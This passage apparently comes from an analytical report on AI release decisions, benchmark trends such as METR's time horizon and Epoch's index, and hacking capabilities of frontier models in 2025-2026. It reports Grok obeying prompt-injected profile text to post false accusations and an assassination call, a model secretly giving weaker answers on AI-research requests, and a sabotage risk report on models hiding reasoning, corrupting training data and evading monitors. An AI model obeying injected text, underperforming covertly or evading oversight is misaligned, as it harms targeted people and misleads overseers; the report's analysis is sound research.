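In August 2026 Grok again repeated inflammatory text written by users. It responded to text in their X profiles with false accusations against Musk and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported that the bot's explanation was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them. The cause may have differed from that of July 2025, but both times xAI had failed to stop Grok from echoing hostile text on X.

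A larger failure followed xAI's release of image generation and editing tools to all users in December 2025. By January, people were using them to make fake sexualised images of real women and, researchers warned, apparently of children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. xAI restricted the tools to paying users, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* demanded immediate action. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the platform.

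Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Virginia alleges that xAI left out safeguards that most major developers use, and misled the public about its repairs in January, when people could still make the images through a separate app and website. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

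New Mexico filed a similar suit on 1 December, alleging that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company that Grok was prone to producing such images. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement does not date the warnings. If the warnings came before the launch, the fault was quite different from OpenAI's in April 2025, because staff had already identified the danger and managers had gone ahead anyway. A new test would do little to correct that. The courts have yet to rule on any of these claims.

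OpenAI's later problems were of another kind, and it changed its reviews again in 2026 after accidents during testing.

### The case for fast release

Both companies argued in 2025 that they learned from their many users. OpenAI wrote that it could not predict every problem, and that real use helped it notice subtle ones such as changes in tone. It said that its tests would sometimes lag behind, but that it would keep moving quickly to fix faults. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said on the night of the July failure that its millions of users helped it find and correct problems quickly.

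Users found the GPT-4o fault within three days and the May fault in Grok within hours, after the companies' own checks had missed both. A public release also lets users compare replies. Someone in a small A/B test may dismiss a single gushing reply, but users can see a pattern when thousands of similar screenshots are shared.

Critics reply that other people are harmed while the companies learn. Tom Suozzi, one of the House members who had written to xAI, warned that firms competing for commercial success must guard against biased and bigoted output. Virginia goes further in its lawsuit, calling Grok's weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", intended to attract users. OpenAI faces a milder form of this commercial pressure. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users missed the old model's warmth, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for subscribers.

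The companies could also learn much of this from fewer users. If one user in 10,000 publicly complained about a fault, a release to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would produce about 500 complaints. OpenAI's small trial in April failed mainly because it recorded whether people liked the answers but gave them little chance to explain what was wrong. The volunteers in its proposed alpha tests could explain the faults they found.

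A release, whether small or large, does not reliably reveal harmful responses that the affected users like. The people who complained about GPT-4o mostly found its flattery annoying or alarming. Users whose delusions the chatbot had just confirmed were more likely to press thumbs-up than to complain.

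## 2025 to 2026: measuring new models against a trend

Users can notice within hours that a chatbot has started to flatter them. They are much less likely to notice that a new model can do a day's programming work when the previous one could do only half a day's, because most never request programming tasks of either length. METR and Epoch AI each publish a measure that can reveal this kind of advance.

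### Timing people on the same tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The METR researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files was a shell script, took people a few seconds. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task was to write custom code for graphics chips so that a program for testing financial trades ran much faster.

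METR then timed people on most of the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and those who attempted the longer tasks earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (√(1 × 4)).

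Each model attempted each task about eight times, using tools that let it run commands on a computer. Software scored the attempts, and the researchers counted each one as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

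Here t is the time people need for the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The fit also gives h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. It could complete tasks 80% of the time only if they took people about 15 minutes or less. Those two figures imply that β was close to 1 (with natural logarithms), in which case the formula reduces to

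odds of success ≈ h ÷ t.

The odds were therefore about 1 to 2 (a 33% chance) for a two-hour task and about 1 to 4 (20%) for a four-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that lists its latest measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

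### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The time horizon had doubled about every 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long but doubled at almost the same rate. Part of the improvement came from models getting better at recovering from mistakes. The researchers examined 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1 model. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures and 2 of the o1 failures.

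The researchers trusted the trend more than any individual model's horizon. If the test tasks are unusually easy for AI given their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the rate of growth hardly changes. The trend is therefore a better guide to how fast the field is moving than to whether one model represents a capability jump, because that judgement depends on the model's own, less reliable horizon.

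In January 2026 METR revised its tests. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the earlier suite. METR measured 14 of the earlier models again. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated growth rate from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. Almost all of this change came from measuring old models with a different set of tasks. METR considers the new suite better, but anyone who had compared a model with the old trend would have had to repeat the comparison.

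In METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

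The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year:

doubling every 7 months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Over two years, the faster rate produces about 100-fold growth, compared with 11-fold at the old rate. It also brings forward the dates that planners care about. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a model would need about 2.6 more doublings, which would take nine or ten months at the faster rate and end around September 2027. Even at the old rate, it would get there by about the middle of 2028.

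By November 2026 the horizon was about a year ahead of the original trend. It was about one hour in early 2025, and doubling every seven months would have taken it to about eight hours 21 months later. With the actual horizon at 27 hours, the lead formula from the start of this report gives 7 × log₂(27 ÷ 8) ≈ 12 months. The change of tasks may account for some of that lead, but is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The lead built up over a series of models that each arrived somewhat early, until METR was describing a new trend, by which a model that would have been a jump in 2025 is now ordinary.

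### One reading of Mythos Preview

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The interval covers log₂(55 ÷ 8.5) ≈ 2.7 doublings. METR was then reporting a doubling time of 105 days, so the top of the interval was about 283 days, or roughly nine months, of normal progress above the bottom. A model several months ahead of trend and a model slightly behind it could both have produced this result.

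The choice of trend also adds uncertainty. METR's January revision gave three doubling times, depending on the earliest models included. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Extended from that point, the three trends give different predictions for April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon in April 2026 | Lead of a 16-hour model |
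|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 8.6 hours | About 6 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 10.9 hours | About 2.4 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 15.3 hours | Less than a week |

An analyst using the long record could have announced a large jump, while one using only recent models would have seen nothing unusual. Applying the confidence interval to the middle row puts Mythos Preview anywhere from six weeks behind the trend to ten months ahead of it, so the time horizon alone could not show whether there had been a jump. Epoch AI's index of hacking tests gave a clearer result for that skill, and Anthropic also compared the model with its predecessors on its own index.

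People can easily read too much into one result. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, although she did not take METR's exact number literally. In November the best public models reached 27 hours. The tasks had changed by then, and non-public models may score higher, but the January forecast now looks fairly good.

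### Many tests on one scale

METR has to run every model on its own tasks, whereas Epoch AI mostly uses existing scores. Because different models have taken different tests, Epoch needed a way to make their scores comparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the paper's five authors.

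The method treats a model's score on a benchmark as a logistic function of the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

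Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, one of difficulty 1 and the other of difficulty 3, both with α = 2.

| Model's ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 27% |
| 3.5 | 99% | 73% |

The three models are equally far apart in ability, but the gap between the second and third looks trivial on the easy benchmark, where scores are nearly at the top, and enormous on the hard one. If enough models have taken both benchmarks, the computer can calculate how much harder the hard one is. It can then place an old model that took only the easy benchmark and a new model that took only the hard one on the same scale.

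That scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index agrees fairly well with METR's results. Ho and colleagues found that a model's estimated ability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon.

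Reducing each model to one number hides its particular strengths. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. If a model became much better at hacking and at nothing else, its overall score would barely move, so an organisation that worries about a specific danger needs an index for that danger as well. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates how difficult the newest benchmarks are, because few models have yet done well on them.

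### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI used the index to look for a change in the pace of progress. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record when they appeared between December 2021 and December 2025. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines met. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and about 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as an acceleration of about 90%.

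Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the trends with and without a break using two standard scores that penalise the extra flexibility. The trend with a break did better on both. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamplings of the data, the trend with a break scored better about 90% of the time on one score and 80% on the other. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

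The evidence that progress sped up is reasonably good, but how much and when are much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the new pace runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one, and its interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare its two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve, which would mean that progress had been accelerating gradually all along.

The analysis used data up to the end of 2025, some twenty months after the break. Nobody could have had strong evidence of the break much sooner, because the new pace was about 7 points a year faster than the old one. After six months, the record score would have been only 3.6 points above the old trend, and a single model's score can easily be wrong by that much. For example, Gemini 3 Pro, which led the index in late 2025, scored 154 with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

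Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for the cause. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. A separate straight line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, described the data best. Those models started at a higher level than the older kind and then improved two to three times as fast. On this account, AI capabilities jumped and began to improve faster at about the same time, starting with OpenAI's o1 in autumn 2024.

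The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not focused their training on work under those conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change.

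### Work that is hard to score

Critics of the time horizon argue that METR's tasks are too tidy. An ordinary project has unclear goals, depends on other people and may take months to show whether it succeeded. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who post the chart often imply that AI could soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading and warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

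Kwa and colleagues gave each of the longer tasks a "messiness" score out of 16, with one point for each feature such as limited resources or a need to coordinate in real time. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered models' success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length predicted. Models were improving about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, but the study could not show whether this held for work messier than anything in the suite.

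In November METR added some of that messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but there are not yet enough results to fit a trend confidently.

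The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger version of the criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. From the same models' benchmark results, he estimated how long a task they should have managed at 80% success. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

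The way people time tasks might explain much of this gap. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If the companies' figures assume a person who already knows the project, the same work counts as a much shorter task. Dividing 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times, which is still large. Naam also converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, which adds another source of error.

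A constant gap would matter little to someone looking for jumps, because if every horizon is ten times too long, the doubling time and each new model's lead stay the same. More seriously, Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends predicted. Four months is only about one doubling at METR's latest rate, which is too short to settle the question. If the difference continues, a model that jumps ahead on METR's chart may have little effect on research inside a company.

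The criticism applies less to some of the dangers that safety reviews cover, such as hacking. A computer can check whether an attack on software worked, just as it can check whether a program runs, so METR's tasks are more like hacking than like choosing a promising research direction.

### Running out of long tasks

A test can locate the 50% point on a model's curve only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. When the model completes nearly everything, many different curves fit the results about equally well, and small choices in the analysis start to affect the estimate. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. The correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). Such an error is worse than one that affects every model equally because it makes the newest models look further ahead of the trend than they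 are.

The long tasks added in the January revision helped, reducing the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But within weeks METR described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. At the start of April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Five weeks later METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours, and the harder tasks arrived in November.

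Long tasks are slow and expensive to prepare because people have to do them first. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take METR 3,200 hours of expert work, more than the 2,529 hours behind all the timings in the original study. At an invented but plausible rate of $300 an hour for scarce specialists, that would cost $960,000. Many attempts would also fail. In the original study, about 460 attempts at one large group of tasks produced only 286 usable times.

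METR has mostly estimated how long tasks take people rather than timing them. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite had times from real people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examined how much such shortcuts matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons changed much more. A consistent error as large as the normal difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because when many people fail a task, the times of the few who succeed understate its difficulty.

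ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias without more data from METR. If the most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, they would have finished faster than a typical expert, and those tasks would look too short. This would lower the measured horizons of the newest models in particular, and could hide part of a jump.

The time horizon is also slow to show a sudden advance. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every release. In mid-2026 its page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The Epoch index includes a model only once it has results on at least four of the index's benchmarks. Both measures are more useful for checking a company's account of a new model than for warning the company before a release.

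### Scales without equal units

In August, Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but a small rise in a benchmark score might reflect a huge gain in real ability, and a large rise might reflect a trivial one. A higher score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another, but it cannot establish how much better, even if the measurements are perfect. If Lewis is right, scores alone cannot settle whether AI progress is accelerating or whether a particular model was a big leap.

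Suppose the best models, released six months apart, have horizons of 1, 4 and 12 hours, and the next one reaches 24. On a linear scale, the last gain was 8 hours, so steady progress would give 20 hours and the new model is ahead of trend. On a logarithmic scale, the last gain was a factor of three, so steady progress would give 36 hours and the same model is behind. Whether there has been a jump therefore depends on the choice of scale, even when everyone agrees on the measurements.

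*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that equal proportional increases in METR's time horizon do not always represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian compared how long each of 228 tasks takes humans with how difficult it was for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The best models passed through this easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, so METR's chart may exaggerate progress in those years. The easy stretch cannot explain the rapid growth since then, because outside it difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

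One reply to Lewis is that analysts have a non-arbitrary way to choose a scale. They can use the one on which past progress was most regular and treat a departure from that regularity as a surprise. Kwa and colleagues compared several curves and found that steady doubling fit the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than growth by a fixed number of hours. With a scale chosen this way, analysts can claim that a model arrived early, even if they cannot claim that it is twice as capable. But Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves found that several kinds of faster-than-linear growth predicted the recent data about equally well, so the record narrows the choice of scale but does not settle it.

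Measuring a model's lead by how long rival developers take to match its score avoids most of the problem. If they take seven months, the lead is seven months on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. But nobody can know that figure until the rivals have caught up, and a company has to finish its safety review long before then.

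## December 2025 to October 2026: the jump in hacking ability and outside checks

In December 2025, OpenAI announced hacking-related precautions for models it had not yet released. Four months later, Anthropic found one of its models so good at hacking that it withheld the model from the public.

### OpenAI's warning

In a capture-the-flag challenge, contestants break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, solved 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) predicted that the company's next models would continue on the same trajectory.

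These scores do not give a model's chance of success on a single attempt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI usually counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a set of 12 attempts. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of success on one attempt would be

1 − (1 − score)^(1/12),

or about 2.6% for GPT-5 and 11% for the newer model. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a roughly fourfold gain per attempt can turn failure on most of a test into success on most of it.

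Real attackers can also try repeatedly, though they risk attracting attention. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios, in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, that the models were concerning mainly because they could work for long periods. He thought defenders would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and some of the gain may have come from the newer model's specialisation. OpenAI nonetheless began planning and testing as though every new model could reach the "High" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws their makers do not know about, or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion into a company or industrial site.

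This policy protects the public if a test misses a skill, but it may place unnecessary safeguards on harmless models. OpenAI trained its models to refuse clearly abusive requests, monitored their use and hired outside experts to try to defeat all its defences together. It also planned to give vetted defenders access to stronger abilities and to set up an advisory council of security specialists.

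OpenAI had taken a similar approach to biological weapons. It issued a warning in June 2025 and the next month released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated "High". It gave no date for hacking. By August 2026 its staff could not rule out that the unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the level above "High".

### The decision to restrict Mythos Preview

In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as a notable jump in hacking ability. Anthropic was already training a stronger model, and early signs worried its staff enough that, for the first time, they spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting colleagues use it widely. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems.

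Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

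Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Anthropic's executives therefore made the company's most consequential release decision of the spring on their own judgement, about a danger the policy did not list. They could have released the model without breaking the policy.

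Late in testing, staff also discovered oversights that could have led them to underestimate Mythos Preview's abilities and to rely too much on monitoring its written reasoning. The model scored near the maximum on many of the company's most objective tests, so staff depended more on trends and colleagues' impressions.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement in capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on one simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

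### Comparing slopes

Anthropic also checked whether its models' general ability was rising faster than before. It made its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which places models and benchmarks on a common scale. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic's staff used only the company's record-setting models and chose one of them as a breakpoint. They fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. They repeated this with each of the last three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, lists the slopes.

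| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The choice of breakpoint makes so much difference because a sudden gain looks steeper over a shorter period. If an index has been rising by 15 points a year and a new model gains 8 points in two months, the slope over those two months is 48 points a year, or 3.2 times the old one. Starting the later line four months earlier adds 5 points of ordinary progress, so the slope becomes 13 points in six months, or 26 points a year, which is only about 1.7 times the old one. The ratio of 4.28 is therefore weak evidence that progress had become four times as fast, since the later line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

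Anthropic was more worried about its choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which left its score with a wide margin of error. To test the result, staff repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models. They also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had seemed like a break from the trend at the time. They concluded that Mythos Preview was probably above the earlier trend but did not know whether later models would be too.

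An outside analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, applied the highest ratio to the two months between the launch of Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. At 4.28 times the usual pace, those two months contained about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. The analysis also used scores read off Anthropic's chart, which gave a smaller estimate. They rose by about 8 points, an increase that had previously taken roughly six months.

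Only two months actually passed, so these estimates put Mythos Preview between four and six and a half months ahead of schedule. Anthropic later reported that the model was 5.8 points above a trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year, which is a lead of about five months. All three figures suggest a jump, but "eight months in two" is the most dramatic description. That description also depends on when Anthropic announced the model, and staff had been using an early version since February.

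Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days after that announcement and was only 1.0 point above the same line, within the normal range of error. This is some evidence that Mythos Preview was one unusually strong model rather than the start of a faster trend. The evidence is limited because Opus 4.7 was the weaker model and its developers had been able to use Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks.

### Explaining the jump

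The cause of the jump mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If earlier models had produced the jump by doing much of the research, Anthropic might have been close to that threshold.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers. Its staff interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had helped them little. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It shared some of those details with outside reviewers. It also noted that a rise in the index reflects the tools researchers used before Mythos Preview existed, and so does not measure how much the model would speed up later work.

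Staff who used Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic argued that research also needs computing power for experiments, and that productivity would have to rise about another tenfold to double the pace of progress. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain speeds it up only about 1.3 times. *Over eight months of progress in two* also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the speed-up at about 1.75 times. On his estimate, a fivefold or sixfold gain would double the pace, and Anthropic would be much nearer its threshold than it believed.

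Anthropic also checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz attributes the jump to the model's size. He thinks Mythos Preview did not break the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that developers' renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since human researchers may have made the larger model possible. The difference in size would also explain why Opus 4.7 stayed on the earlier trend, if that model was smaller.

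### What Project Glasswing achieved

Epoch AI's June 2026 review put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting known flaws. Some sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's members received a much stronger one. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference.

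The practical effect on defence is less certain. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations with access to the model had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the newest AI models had done a year's worth of its penetration testing in less than three weeks.

The organisations had also started to spend far more on searching. If they had searched three times as much with an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this work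 were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered most, both of which save human reviewers time.

The restriction gave defenders time to start repairs before most attackers had a comparable tool. It is harder to tell how much safer this made their software, because Epoch AI counted the flaws that organisations recorded, not the ones they fixed. Open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier in April, according to the American testing agency CAISI. If that lag also applies to hacking, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview around the end of 2026.

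### The general release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 was for selected organisations, and Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, was for the public. Fable 5 could refuse a risky request, or pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user about the switch. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The company used the same two-part arrangement for the next version in September.

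Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview, but it made Fable 5 generally available and restricted what most people could do with it. The general release lets far more people benefit, including maintainers of small software projects who were not in Project Glasswing. But it also gives attackers access to the model, and they might get a dangerous request past the safeguards by rewording it. The safeguards may also block legitimate work by security specialists, because defenders and attackers often need the same information.

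Anthropic also at first made Fable 5 give weaker answers to requests for help with building highly capable AI, without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic later modified this restriction. A hidden restriction like this could mislead outside researchers as well as customers. Anyone who tested the public model's skill at AI research would have underestimated it, and might have missed a jump.

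### Anthropic's first risk report

Restricting who can use a model does little to reduce the danger that the model might act against its developer. Anthropic covers this danger, among others, in its risk reports, which present its evidence about how much risk its models pose. It published a trial version in October 2025, partly to practise for future obligations under its policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

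The report examined nine ways Claude Opus 4 could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a weakness in computer code or corrupting the training data of a future model. It gave three general reasons for reassurance: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to another.

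Anthropic gave METR the full report, an internal review of it, sample data from its behavioural tests and written answers to questions. METR's staff also interviewed key employees. They asked how Anthropic had checked its monitoring systems and whether any employee had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report or its evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirmed that the company had marked its redactions accurately in the public version. METR thought the redactions reasonable because they hid technical details that would plausibly help competitors.

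METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic's tests might miss harmful tendencies that influenced Opus 4's actions without appearing in its written reasoning. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited. METR's draft review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. After Anthropic revised its report in response, the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant problems.

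### METR's growing doubts

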